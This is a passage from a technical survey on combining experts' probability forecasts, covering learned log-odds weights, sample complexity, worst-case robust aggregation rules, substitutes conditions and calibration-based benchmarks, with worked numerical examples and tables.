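Suppose there are weights h_1, …, h_N such that, for every signal, the weights of the experts who see it add up to one. A weighted sum of the experts' evidence then counts each signal exactly once, so

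L* = L_0 + h_1(L_1 − L_0) + … + h_N(L_N − L_0)

The fully informed forecast is thus linear in the experts' log odds, even though the aggregator never sees a signal. The weights need not sum to 1. For example, if no two experts share a signal, every weight is 1. Some weights may be negative, as in this example with three experts.

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
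| Expert 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Adding the first two experts' evidence counts signal 2 twice, and subtracting the third expert's evidence corrects this. Suppose the prior is 1/2, each signal points to the right outcome 3/4 of the time, and only signal 2 points to the event. Experts 1 and 2 each have one signal for the event and one against it, so they say 50%. Expert 3 says 75%. The fully informed forecast is 25%, because two of the three signals point against the event. The third expert's optimism is a reason to lower the forecast because it shows that the other two must each have private evidence against the event.

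### Learning the weights from outcomes

The aggregator does not know the matrix, the number of signals or their reliability, but it needs only the weights h. Babichenko and Garber learn these weights by online gradient descent under log loss. We assume for now that the aggregator knows the prior. The weights start at zero, so the first forecast is the prior itself. Each round has four steps.

1. The aggregator subtracts L_0 from the log odds of each report, which leaves expert i's evidence e_i,t.
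2. It forecasts the probability p_t whose log odds are L_0 + h_1,t e_1,t + … + h_N,t e_N,t.
3. After seeing the outcome, it changes each weight by −η(p_t − y_t)e_i,t, where η is the step size.
4. If the length of the weight vector now exceeds a limit W, it scales all the weights down to that length.

If the event happens, p_t − y_t is negative, so experts with evidence for the event gain weight and those with evidence against it lose weight. The log loss is convex in the weights, so the standard analysis gives a bound of order WZ√T on the regret against any fixed weights within the length limit, where Z is the greatest length of the vector of the experts' evidence. One set of fixed weights produces the fully informed forecast in every round, so the same bound applies to the expected regret against that forecast.

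What remains is to limit W and Z. The limit on W involves the smallest singular value of A, written σ, which is the smallest factor by which the matrix can change the length of a vector of evidence. If σ is close to zero, strong evidence can nearly cancel out in every report. If σ is positive, the reports determine all the z_j, and the best weights have a length of at most √N/σ. Provided no report is closer to 0 or 1 than 1/√T, Z is of order √N ln T. Multiplying the two gives regret of order

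(N/σ) √T

up to logarithmic factors.

In the example above, σ is about 0.52. If expert 3 saw signals 1 and 3 instead, σ would be 1 and all three weights would be 1/2. Babichenko and Garber cite a result that σ is at least of order √N for most random matrices of zeros and ones with substantially more experts than signals. This lowers the regret to order √(NT).

For three experts with σ = 1, a prior of 1/2 and 10,000 rounds without extreme reports, the standard regret bound is about 1,700, or 0.17 per round. By comparison, always forecasting 50% would give a total log loss of 6,931. The bound is loose partly because it comes from gradient descent. The problem is a logistic regression of outcomes on the experts' evidence, so the averaging method of Foster and colleagues from the previous section would reduce the regret to order N ln T, but it would need far more computing.

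### Reports close to zero or one

Very confident reports have large log odds, which would make the gradient steps too big. Babichenko and Garber therefore set a threshold τ = 1/√T, which is 1% for 10,000 rounds, and apply a fixed rule, without learning, in rounds with reports beyond it. If at least one expert reports τ or less and none reports 1 − τ or more, the aggregator forecasts Nτ. In the opposite case it forecasts 1 − Nτ, and if there are extreme reports on both sides, it forecasts 1/2.

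This works because calibrated experts are rarely confident and wrong. The event happens in at most a fraction τ of the cases in which a given expert says τ or less. Summing over the N experts, it happens in at most a fraction Nτ of the cases in which at least one expert says τ or less. The probability that one expert says τ or less while another says 1 − τ or more is at most 2Nτ. The expected log loss in an average round is therefore of order N ln T/√T, and the total is of order N√T ln T. The argument holds for any correlation among the experts.

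The factor N is necessary. Babichenko and Garber describe an information structure in which the prior is 1/4 and each expert is equally likely to say 1/N or 1/2 − 1/N. With 100 experts, at least one says 1% in almost every round, and the event still happens in about 22% of those rounds. The rule also requires T to be much larger than N². With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, Nτ is 1, so a single report of 1% would make the aggregator forecast the event with certainty.

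### When the aggregator does not know the prior

If the prior never changes, the aggregator can estimate it. In Babichenko and Garber's method, the aggregator forecasts 50% for the first N√T/σ rounds and records how often the event happens. It then runs gradient descent with that frequency as the prior. With three experts, σ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the first phase lasts 300 rounds, and the standard error of the estimate is about three percentage points if the prior is near 1/2. Estimating the prior this way does not change the order of the regret.

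If the aggregator knows the prior in every round, even an adversary may change the prior and the reliability of the signals from round to round. The best weights depend only on who sees which signals, and the matrix stays fixed.

If the prior changes and the aggregator does not know it, learning can fail completely. Arieli and colleagues give an example with two information structures and many experts, who each forecast 25% or 75%. The table shows the share of experts who forecast 75%.

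| Prior | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 75% | 25% |
| 7/10 | 96% | 75% |

Someone who knows the prior and sees enough reports can identify the outcome almost with certainty. But if three quarters of the experts say 75%, the event happens if the prior is 1/2 and does not happen if it is 7/10. An adversary can choose the structure with prior 1/2 with probability 3/8 and the one with prior 7/10 with probability 5/8. The two explanations then each have probability 3/16, so the best forecast for someone who does not know the prior is 50%.

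The other two patterns still identify the outcome. The adversary therefore adds a third structure in which 96% of the experts say 75% when the event does not happen, then a fourth that matches the third, and so on. In a long chain of such structures, almost every pattern is equally likely to mean yes or no. Babichenko and Garber let the adversary draw a structure from the chain afresh in each round, so past outcomes do not help. With enough experts, the regret gets arbitrarily close to T ln 2, the loss from always saying 50%.

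This result applies only to large groups of experts, because Arieli and colleagues' lower bound on one-round regret under Brier loss, 1/4 − 3√(ln N/N), is positive only when the number of experts N is about 1,000 or more. With two such experts, one-round rules have much better guarantees, even when the prior is unknown.

The problem does not arise for some matrices. In the example, the weights 1, 1 and −1 sum to one, so L_0 cancels and the fully informed log odds are L_1 + L_2 − L_3. Expert 3 sees only evidence that everybody has, and Expert 3's report replaces the prior.

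### When reports hide the evidence

Without expert 3, the other two experts' reports do not determine the fully informed forecast. These two experts still share signal 2, and each signal is still right 3/4 of the time. Suppose again that only signal 2 points to the event. Both experts say 50%, and the fully informed forecast is 25%. If instead signals 1 and 3 point to the event and signal 2 does not, both experts again say 50%, but the fully informed forecast is 75%.

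The two cases have the same probability, 3/32, so an aggregator who sees two reports of 50% cannot improve on a forecast of 50%. In these rounds the expected log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.562 for the fully informed forecast. Averaged over all rounds, the difference is about 0.024. A record of any length would leave this difference, even if the aggregator knew the matrix and the reliability of every signal.

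Babichenko and Garber generalize the example by proving that no aggregator can guarantee a vanishing average regret if two combinations of evidence with different totals can produce the same reports. They also prove that learning is possible if the reports determine every z_j. In 2018 they left open the case in which the reports determine the total but not its parts. The simplest instance is a single expert who sees two signals, where the aggregator can just copy the expert's forecast. More generally, the reports determine the total if and only if some weights count every signal once. Neyman states the same condition for such weights to be optimal. Gradient descent requires only that such weights exist and that their length is limited, so it works in this case too. The published version, *Learning Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (Babichenko and Garber, 2021),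 characterizes exactly when learning is possible.

The table shows whether the aggregator can learn the fully informed forecast when the matrix is fixed.

| Can weights count every signal once? | Prior and signal reliability | Prior known | Prior unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | fixed | yes | yes |
| Yes | changing | yes | not in general |
| No | fixed or changing | no | no |

### How long a record the aggregator needs

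When the experts' reports don't reveal all their evidence, an aggregator can still aim for the best forecast given the reports. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, ask how many past rounds it needs to get close to that forecast if every round is an independent draw from the same information structure. Close means that, with high probability, the aggregator's expected Brier loss exceeds that of the best forecast by at most ε. An excess of 0.01 corresponds to a typical difference of ten percentage points between the two forecasts.

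Let k be the number of different signals that each expert can receive. The next table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and its last two columns use k = 11 and ε = 0.01.

| Assumption | Rounds that suffice | Rounds that are necessary | Five experts | Ten experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | k^N/ε² | k^(N−2)/ε | 133,000 to 1.6 billion | 21 billion to 260 trillion |
| Babichenko and Garber's model | N²/ε² | unknown | at most 250,000 | at most 1 million |
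| Conditional independence | 1/ε² | 1/ε | 100 to 10,000 | 100 to 10,000 |

Without assumptions, the aggregator can count how often the event follows each forecast profile, but the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of experts. Lin and Chen prove that no cleverer method avoids exponential growth. In their proof, the prior is 1/2 and all combinations of signals are equally likely when the event does not happen. When it happens, the combinations follow an unknown distribution D. Every candidate for D gives each expert the same individual relationship between signals and outcomes, so the experts' separate track records contain no useful information. The best forecast for a combination s is

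D(s)/(D(s) + 1/k^N)

An aggregator who knew these forecasts could solve for D, so learning to combine the reports is about as hard as learning an unknown distribution over all combinations of signals.

Under conditional independence, only the prior is unknown. Estimating it from the event's frequency and putting the estimate into the formula is risky, because the formula raises the prior odds to the power N − 1. Suppose the true prior is 50%, the estimate is 52% and the correct combined forecast is 50%. The error lowers the forecast to 48% with two experts and to 18% with 20.

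Lin and Chen instead try every possible value of the prior and keep the one that would have had the lowest loss on past rounds. This takes about 1/ε² rounds regardless of the number of experts, because the rules differ only in the prior, which is a single number, and their error has to be small only on average.

About 1/ε rounds are enough when many experts all have strong evidence, because the number of reports above the prior then almost determines the outcome. With ε = 0.01, the theorem for this case requires more than 670 experts. About 1/ε rounds are also enough when all the experts have very weak evidence, because their reports stay close to the prior and so reveal it. Lin and Chen conjecture that the number of rounds needed grows as 1/ε in general, and they prove this for information structures in which no combination of signals and outcome is especially rare.

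They also note that four well-known studies of forecast combination covered 24, 69, 87 and 100 events. These records are far too short to learn an arbitrary information structure for five experts. Even under conditional independence, none exceeds the rough minimum of 100 rounds needed for an excess loss of 0.01.

### A common prior and fixed sources

*Partial Information Framework* (2015), which models forecasters with overlapping information, calls the common prior a "substantive assumption". It suggests that the decision-maker choose the prior, compute it from past outcomes or estimate it from the forecasts. A common prior is reasonable for daily rain, since climate records give a base rate for each date. Political questions are harder, because one person might put the prior probability of a coup at 1% and another at 5%. If ten experts have conditionally independent evidence and their forecasts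 stay the same, changing the prior from 1% to 5% divides the combined odds by about 2.8 million.

The assumption matters less when the same kind of event recurs. If each expert keeps the same prior from one event to the next, differences between the experts' priors add a constant to the weighted sum of log odds, and the aggregator can learn this constant along with the weights. If the experts' priors change from question to question, one constant is not enough.

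Babichenko and Garber defend the fixed matrix by arguing that forecasting agencies seldom change their models. This is plausible for weather services and for computer models with fixed inputs. It is less plausible for people who answer varied questions, because two analysts may read the same report about one country and different reports about another. Suppose that the prior is 1/2, each signal is right 70% of the time, and two experts see the same signal in half of the rounds and separate signals in the other half. When both say 70%, the right forecast is 70% if they saw the same signal and 84.5% if they saw separate ones. An aggregator who cannot tell the cases apart does best with 75.3%, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

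Conditional independence of the underlying signals is also a strong assumption, since two instruments may fail in the same storm and two polls may miss the same voters. But a weighted sum of log odds can be optimal even when the signals are correlated given the outcome. Neyman proves this for a prior of 1/2 and signals that follow a joint normal distribution whose means change sign with the outcome while the covariances stay the same.

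If the model is wrong, the aggregator loses the guarantee against the fully informed forecast. It keeps the guarantee against the best fixed weights as long as it knows the prior and the reports are not extreme, because the analysis of gradient descent holds for any sequence. The rain example violates conditional independence, since the two experts disagree on every rainy day. With the base rate of 4/9 as the prior, the formula for independent evidence forecasts 56%, 24% and 56% in the three groups. Its total log loss over 2,700 days is 1,437, compared with 1,613 for the best logarithmic pool. The best fixed weights on the experts' evidence, about 2.7 each, reduce the loss to 1,217. Forecasting the frequency of rain given both reports would have a loss of 1,146.

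## One-round rules with worst-case guarantees

An aggregator needs many comparable rounds to learn the fully informed forecast, and may never get them. Arieli and colleagues give the example of a patient with two conflicting prognoses, who cannot wait to see which doctor builds up the better record. They add that even an aggregator who expects many rounds has to forecast in the first one. Without a record, the aggregator can fix a rule in advance and work out how badly it could do if the experts' evidence were related in the worst possible way.

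### A game between aggregator and adversary

Arieli and colleagues treat the choice of a rule as a game with four steps.

1. Both players know a class of information structures, such as all those with two experts and conditionally independent signals.
2. The aggregator chooses a rule f that turns every forecast profile into a forecast.
3. The adversary, who knows f, chooses an information structure from the class. The experts know this structure and report honestly.
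4. The aggregator's regret is the expected Brier loss of f minus that of the fully informed forecast p*.

Given all the signals, the event has probability p*, so this regret equals the average of (f − p*)². A regret of 0.0225 corresponds to a typical difference of 15 percentage points between f and p*.

If the class contains every information structure, no rule can guarantee a regret below 1/4, and always forecasting 50% achieves this bound. The worst case is the earlier example in which the event happens exactly when two signals differ.

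The benchmark uses signals that the reports do not reveal. Arieli and colleagues prove that the value stays at 1/4 even against a forecaster who knows the information structure but sees only the reports. Their adversary changes the probabilities slightly, so that each expert says, for example, 49.5% or 50.5%. In one structure the event happens exactly when the reports match, and in another exactly when they differ. A forecaster who knows which structure applies is never wrong, while the aggregator can hardly do better than forecasting 50%.

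### The lower bound for two independent experts

When two experts have conditionally independent signals, the aggregator is missing only the prior. If it knew the prior, it could compute the fully informed forecast exactly with the formula for independent evidence. Arieli and colleagues' adversary therefore hides the prior. For some x below 1/2, the adversary tosses a fair coin to choose between two structures.

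| Prior | Each expert's possible reports | Right forecast after two reports of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0% or 50% | 1 − x |
| 1 − x | 50% or 100% | x |

With the low prior, a report of 50% is evidence for the event, and two such reports raise its probability to 1 − x. With the high prior, they are evidence against the event and lower its probability to x. An aggregator who sees 50% twice cannot tell which prior holds, so it does best by forecasting 50%, which gives a squared error of (1/2 − x)². Every other pair of reports contains a 0% or 100%, which the aggregator can safely copy.

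It remains to calculate how often both experts say 50%. In the first structure, an expert always says 50% if the event is going to happen, and does so with probability x/(1 − x) if it is not. Both therefore say 50% with probability

x + (1 − x)(x/(1 − x))² = x/(1 − x)

and the second structure gives the same figure by symmetry. The expected regret is

x/(1 − x) × (1/2 − x)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 4x² − 6x + 1 = 0, so the adversary's best choice is x = (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.19. The regret is then (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225. In 24% of cases, both experts report 50%, and the right forecast is either 81% or 19%, depending on the structure. Even an aggregator who knows the adversary's plan cannot get a lower average regret, so every rule has a regret of at least 0.0225 under at least one of the two structures.

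### Guessing the prior from the reports

Arieli and colleagues' average-prior rule takes the average of the two reports, m, as a guess at the prior and then adds up the evidence as usual:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = L_1 + L_2 − ln(m/(1 − m))

where L_1 and L_2 are the log odds of the reports. For Yahoo's 60% and the Weather Channel's 90%, m is 75%. The combined odds are 1.5 × 9/3 = 4.5, which gives a forecast of 81.8%.

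Although the experts' evidence can take infinitely many forms, finding the rule's worst case requires searching over only five numbers: the prior and two possible reports from each of the two experts. For a given prior, the regret is linear in the distribution of each expert's reports, and every such distribution is a mixture of distributions that have the same average and at most two values. The adversary therefore never needs more than two possible reports per expert.

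Arieli and colleagues searched by computer and found a maximum regret of 0.0260. In the worst case, the prior is 12%, the first expert has no further information and always says 12%, and the second says 0% or 74.6%. When the second says 74.6%, that is the right forecast. But the rule uses 43% as its estimate of the prior, so the first expert's 12% counts as evidence against the event, and the combined forecast is 34%.

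Guessing the prior slightly differently, as 0.98m for averages m up to 50% and as 0.98m + 0.02 for higher averages, lowers the maximum to 0.0250. Arieli and colleagues conjecture that the original rule attains the lower bound of 0.0225 when both experts' signals follow the same distribution.

### Letting a computer find the rule

In *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) come closer to the lower bound by having a computer play both sides of the game. They replace the class of structures with a finite list and give each structure the same weight. The computer then repeats three steps.

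1. It finds the best rule for the current weights. For each forecast profile, this is an average of the fully informed forecasts under the different structures, weighted by how likely each structure is given the profile.
2. It calculates this rule's regret under every structure on the list.
3. It shifts weight exponentially towards the structures with high regret.

The final rule averages all the rules found along the way. The method uses the same exponential weighting that aggregators apply to experts, but here the adversary applies it to information structures. With n structures on the list, 25 ln n/ε² repetitions bring the worst-case regret over the list within ε of the smallest possible value.

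Guo, Hartline and colleagues extend the guarantee from the list to all structures with two conditionally independent experts by limiting either the reports to a grid of values or how much the rule's output can change when the reports change slightly. Their rule has a regret of 0.0226. A small gap to the lower bound remains because they kept the grid coarse to save computing time. The rule differs from earlier ones mainly when both experts are confident and agree. If both report 10%, the average-prior rule also gives 10%, while the computed rule gives a lower probability.

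They also tested other worst-case criteria. Minimizing the maximum loss is unhelpful because the adversary can choose experts who know nothing about an event with a prior of 1/2, and always forecasting 50% is then an optimal rule. Minimizing the ratio of the rule's loss to the fully informed forecast's loss gives most weight to a few structures. In their comparison over many structures, the rule that minimizes the difference between these two losses had the lowest losses overall.

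### A closed formula with one parameter

The computed rule is a large table of numbers. Chen, Peng and Tang, in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, found a formula that does equally well:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α(L_1 + L_2)

With α = 1/2 this is the equal-weight logarithmic pool, and with α = 1 it adds up the evidence as if the prior were 1/2. The best value is α = 0.5168, for which the maximum regret is 0.022599, within 0.00006 of the lower bound. A nearly optimal rule for two independent experts is therefore almost the same as the logarithmic pool. If both experts forecast 70%, the rule gives 70.6%, whereas the fully informed forecast would be 92.7% with a prior of 30% and 37.7% with a prior of 90%. The safest rule stays close to 70% because the aggregator does not know the prior, which determines whether the forecast should be higher or lower.

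In the worst case for this rule, one expert again knows nothing beyond the prior, which is 81.3%, and always reports it. The other expert reports either 20.0% or 99.8%. When the reports are 81.3% and 20.0%, the right forecast is 20.0%, but the rule gives 51.1%. Chen, Peng and Tang found this case with a broad numerical search and then checked it on a grid with steps of 0.00001.

These figures depend on conditional independence. In the rain example, where the two experts disagree on every rainy day, the formula forecasts 50%, 32.8% and 50% in the three groups. Its average loss is 0.054 higher than that of forecasting the frequency of rain given both reports, and this gap is more than twice the guaranteed maximum.

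### When even perfect evidence leaves uncertainty

The results so far assume that the experts' signals are independent once the outcome is fixed, so enough signals would reveal whether it will rain. Real weather services observe pressure and humidity, which determine only how likely rain is. Chen, Peng and Tang therefore assume that the weather is in one of two hidden states, each with its own probability of rain, and that the signals are independent once the state is fixed. The aggregator knows neither the two probabilities nor how common each state is.

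This makes agreement harder to interpret. If both experts say 5/6, they may have independent evidence that together makes rain almost certain. Or they may both know that the current weather conditions give a 5/6 chance of rain, in which case 5/6 is already the right forecast.

The lower bound for this problem uses two structures, which the adversary chooses with equal probability. In both, the hidden states are equally likely and each expert forecasts 1/6 or 5/6.

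| Chance of rain in the two states | Right forecast if both say 1/6 | If they disagree | If both say 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5/6 | 4.9% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1/6 and 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 95.1% |

In the first structure, a report of 5/6 shows for certain that the weather is in the rainier state, so the other expert's 1/6 is irrelevant. In the second, a report of 1/6 shows for certain that it is in the drier state. The experts disagree 3/16 of the time, and the aggregator can then do no better than forecast 50%, which is off by 1/3. This contributes 0.0208 to the regret, and the other pairs of reports bring the total to 31/1326, or about 0.0234.

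With α = 0.585, the same log-odds formula has a maximum regret of 0.0255. The best possible guarantee lies between these two figures. The table compares the rules in both settings.

| Rule | Forecast from 60% and 90% | Maximum regret if the states are "rain" and "no rain" | If the chances of rain are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 75.0% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Average prior | 81.8% | 0.0260 | 0.0311 |
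| Average prior, adjusted | 81.4% | 0.0250 | 0.0303 |
| Computed rule | – | 0.0226 | – |
| Log odds, α = 0.5168 | 79.3% | 0.0226 | – |
| Log odds, α = 0.585 | 82.1% | – | 0.0255 |
| Lower bound for any rule | – | 0.0225 | 0.0234 |

The aggregator may also know how often each expert gives each forecast, for instance from old reports without outcomes. In the simpler setting, this knowledge removes the regret, because the aggregator can compute the prior from a calibrated expert's average forecast. It helps much less if the chances of rain are unknown. Chen, Peng and Tang prove that the worst-case regret is then still at least 0.0225, and a version of their formula attains 0.0228. With unrestricted correlation, the best achievable worst-case regret remains 1/4.

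### When one expert knows strictly more

In another natural class of structures, one expert sees everything the other sees and something more. The fully informed forecast is then the better-informed expert's report, but the aggregator does not know which expert that is. Arieli and colleagues found that the exact value for this class is again (5√5 − 11)/8.

Two obvious rules, averaging the reports and copying the more extreme one, do much worse. If one expert knows the outcome and the other says 50%, the simple average is always off by 25 percentage points, which gives a regret of 0.0625. Copying the more extreme report can be worse still. Suppose the less informed expert says 20% or 80%. After 20%, the better informed expert says 0% or 70%, and after 80%, 100% or 30%. When the reports are 20% and 70%, the rule copies 20% because it is more extreme, but the right forecast is 70%. Errors like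 this give the rule a regret of 0.0714.

The optimal rule lies between these two. It takes a weighted average in which a report x has a weight proportional to 1/(x(1 − x)), so reports near 0 or 1 count for more. If the reports are more than 40 percentage points apart, the weights are proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)) instead. For reports of 60% and 90%, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, and the forecast is 81.8%. The average-prior rule gives the same forecast as the optimal rule whenever the reports are within 40 points of each other, as they are here.

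The rule does not require knowing the possible chances of rain, so Chen, Peng and Tang could show that the value stays the same when those chances are unknown.

### More than two experts and the substitutes condition

Adding experts makes the regret worse. With many conditionally independent experts and an unknown prior, the regret returns to 1/4, because the adversary can use the chain of information structures described in the previous section. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) obtains positive results for larger groups by changing both the class of information structures and the measure of success.

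They measure a rule by the share of the possible improvement it achieves. If always forecasting the prior loses 0.25, the fully informed forecast loses 0.15 and the rule loses 0.20, the share is one half. Their results cover forecasts of any numerical quantity, including the 0 or 1 outcome of a yes-or-no event.

Their class requires the experts' signals to be substitutes, which roughly means that each further signal adds less the more signals one already has. The rain example violates this condition. Forecasting the base rate gives a loss of 0.247, and either expert's report alone lowers it by 0.025. Once one report is known, the other lowers the loss by a further 0.074, three times as much.

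Under weak substitutes, the simplest version of the condition, a signal never reduces the expected squared error by more when one already knows additional signals. The separate improvements from the N signals therefore add up to at least the improvement from all of them together, so following an expert chosen at random achieves at least 1/N of that joint improvement.

No rule can guarantee more than 1/N under weak substitutes. Neyman and Roughgarden prove this with a method from cryptography that splits a secret among N people so that any r of them can reconstruct it but fewer than r learn nothing. The outcome is the secret, and r is a random number from 1 to N that all the experts know. When r is greater than 1, every expert reports the prior, which gives the aggregator no information. But averaged over r, each extra signal is worth exactly 1/N of the total, so the signals are weak substitutes.

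They therefore use a stronger condition, projective substitutes. It requires that when any group of experts A predicts the combined forecast of any other group B, announcing any expert's signal to both groups does not increase A's expected squared error. The structure in which the event happens when two signals differ fails this condition. Expert 2 at first always forecasts 50%, so expert 1 can predict that forecast perfectly. Once expert 2 hears expert 1's signal, expert 2 knows the outcome, and expert 1's squared error rises to 1/4.

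Under projective substitutes, simple averaging guarantees a share of about 1.87/N for large N. The proof distinguishes two cases. If the experts' forecasts differ widely, averaging them gains a lot over following one at random, and if they do not, each forecast is already fairly accurate. An aggregator who knows the prior can do better by extremizing the average:

p = prior + d × (average − prior)

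The recommended factor d is 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3, about 1.73, as the group grows. If five experts average 70% and the prior is 50%, the combined forecast is 80.6%. The factor is a compromise between 1, which is right when all the experts have the same evidence, and N, which is right when each has a separate part of a sum.

| Experts | Random expert | Simple average | Limit for any rule without the prior | Extremized average with the prior |
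|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 56% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 27% | 31% |

These figures are a good reason to average the experts' forecasts rather than pick one expert, and to extremize when the prior is known. But they are weak guarantees of accuracy, because with seven experts the best of these rules might achieve less than a third of the possible improvement.

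### Asking the experts more questions

*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) keeps the worst-case approach but lets the aggregator ask experts for more than a forecast. In its model, a quantity is the sum of independent signals with mean zero, and each signal is visible to a subset of the experts.

Suppose three experts have private signals of 2, −1 and 3, and all see a common signal of 4. They report 6, 3 and 7, while the four signals total 8. The reports alone do not reveal how much of each report comes from the common signal. With 100 such experts and signals of equal variance, even the best rule based on their reports removes only about 4% of the variance of the total, because a small error in estimating the common signal shifts the estimate of every private one.

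The aggregator can solve the problem by also asking the first expert to predict the second expert's report. The first expert answers 4, because the common signal is the only part of that report they know. The aggregator can then subtract 4 from each report to find the private signals, and add those to the common signal.

N questions are enough for any pattern of overlap. The first expert forecasts the total, the second forecasts what remains after subtracting the first expert's answer, and so on. In the example, the answers are 6, −1 and 3, which add up to 8. With only d questions, the best guaranteed share of the variance is d/N, so each question adds 1/N.

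Frongillo and colleagues also show how to reward the answers with proper losses, scoring each one against the outcome or other experts' answers, so that honesty is an equilibrium. But the experts need to know how everyone's evidence overlaps, which the aggregator doesn't know. Later questions also require long chains of reasoning about other people's beliefs. If the questions may involve only a limited number of experts and levels of reasoning, the rules they study need more than about √N of each to bring the error close to zero, however many questions the aggregator asks. The model also suits quantities such as economic growth better than probabilities, because a sum of many independent parts can easily fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

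Extra questions help less in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023), which studies yes-or-no advice. Two experts each recommend an action and predict the other's recommendation, and regret is the loss in the probability of choosing correctly. If the experts' signals can be correlated in any way, the predictions do not lower the worst-case regret of 0.5. If the signals are conditionally independent, following the expert who predicts the other more accurately lowers it to 1/3. But in that case, tossing a coin when the experts disagree achieves 0.25 without any predictions, and no rule that uses them does better.

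### One-round guarantees over many rounds

The constants for two experts are regrets per round, so the log-odds formula guarantees a total regret of at most 0.0226T over T rounds, or 226 over 10,000 rounds. The Aggregating Algorithm guarantees a total regret of at most 0.35 for two experts, however many rounds there are. But its regret is relative only to the better expert, while the log-odds formula's is relative to the fully informed forecast. Which guarantee is stronger therefore depends on how much combining the experts' evidence improves on the better expert's forecasts.

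The table gives expected total Brier losses over 1,000 rounds in two cases. In the first, the prior is 1/2 and two experts have conditionally independent signals that are each right 70% of the time. The second is the formula's worst case, in which one expert knows nothing.

| | Two equally good experts | One expert knows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informed forecast | 181.0 | 38.8 |
| Better expert | 210.0 | 38.8 |
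| Aggregating Algorithm, at most | 210.3 | 39.2 |
| Log-odds formula | 192.2 | 61.4 |

In the first case, the fixed formula beats both experts from the start, while the algorithm is only guaranteed to match them. In the second, the algorithm has the better guarantee from the sixteenth round onwards. No other one-round rule avoids this problem. Arieli and colleagues report that the lower bound of 0.0225 also holds when the benchmark is the better of two conditionally independent experts, because a single pair of reports does not show which expert is better informed.

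An aggregator with a growing record can combine the two methods by giving the formula to the Aggregating Algorithm as a third expert. The total loss is then at most 192.8 in the first case and 39.4 in the second.

With a long enough record, it becomes better to learn the prior as well. Lin and Chen's bounds for conditionally independent experts imply that learning takes between about 44 and 2,000 past rounds, ignoring constants, to reach an excess loss of 0.0226. A fixed rule achieves the same excess loss with no record if the experts are honest, apply Bayes' rule correctly and have conditionally independent evidence.

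## Combining forecasts known only to be calibrated

The best one-round rules rely on a hard-to-check assumption about how the experts' evidence is related, usually conditional independence. Calibration is easier to check because it concerns each expert separately. It can be enough to produce better forecasts than any single expert's, provided the aggregator knows how often each forecast profile occurs.

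Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent combination of experts' opinions*, define an expert as someone who shares your view of the world but knows more, so that you would adopt their opinion as your own. A calibrated forecaster meets a similar standard in terms of frequencies. The event happens in 70% of the rounds where they say 70%, so 70% is the right forecast for someone who hears only their report. But if a second calibrated forecaster says 40%, the aggregator cannot adopt both forecasts. The aggregator could ignore everyone else if the first forecaster remained calibrated even among rounds where the others' reports were the same. Ordinary calibration does not imply this stronger property, which *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) calls cross-calibration.

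### Solving for the frequency of rain

In the rain example, let a, b and c be the unknown shares of rainy days in groups A, B and C. Expert 2 says 2/3 only in group A, so a = 2/3. Expert 1 says 1/3 in groups A and B, which are equally large, so

(a + b)/2 = 1/3

and therefore b = 0. It never rains when both experts say 1/3. By the same reasoning, expert 1's reports of 2/3 give c = 2/3.

Such a calculation can magnify small calibration errors. If the frequency after each report can differ from the report by up to ε, b can be as high as 3ε. With errors of up to five percentage points, it could rain on 15% of the days in group B.

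### The best guarantee that calibration supports

Guo and colleagues generalize this calculation. Let P(e) be the share of rounds with forecast profile e, and f(e) the unknown frequency of the event in those rounds. For every expert i and every value x that the expert reports, calibration requires that

sum of P(e) f(e) over the profiles in which expert i says x = x × (share of rounds in which expert i says x)

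These equations are linear in the unknown frequencies, which must also lie between 0 and 1. Usually many sets of frequencies satisfy them. For example, five experts who each use eleven values together provide 55 equations in up to 161,051 unknowns.

The decision-maker chooses a rule that assigns an action, possibly a random one, to each profile. A rule's value is its payoff under the worst frequencies that satisfy the equations, and the highest such value is the robust max-min benchmark. For a fixed rule, finding the worst frequencies is a linear minimization problem. Linear-programming duality turns it into an equivalent maximization, so solving a single linear program gives both the best rule and its worst-case payoff. With two actions and all 161,051 profiles, that program has about 483,000 variables.

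The benchmark is at least as high as the payoff from the best policy that uses a single expert's reports. The decision-maker could adopt that policy, and calibration fixes its payoff by determining how often the event follows each of that expert's reports. If the experts are only calibrated to within ε and payoffs lie between −U and U, the benchmark could fall short of the single-expert policy's payoff by up to 4εU per round. The benchmark never exceeds the payoff of someone who knows the true frequencies, because the worst case covers those frequencies too.

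Guo and colleagues give an example in which the decision-maker falls short of this upper limit. The event has a prior probability of 1/2, and two experts have conditionally independent evidence, but the decision-maker knows only that the experts are calibrated. The last column of the table below follows from the calibration equations.

| Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Share of rounds | True frequency of the event | Range that calibration allows |
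|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 11/42 | 9.1% | 0% to 27.3% |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 10/42 | 60.0% | 40.0% to 70.0% |
| 2/3 | 1/6 | 7/42 | 28.6% | 0% to 42.9% |
| 2/3 | 3/4 | 14/42 | 85.7% | 78.6% to 100% |

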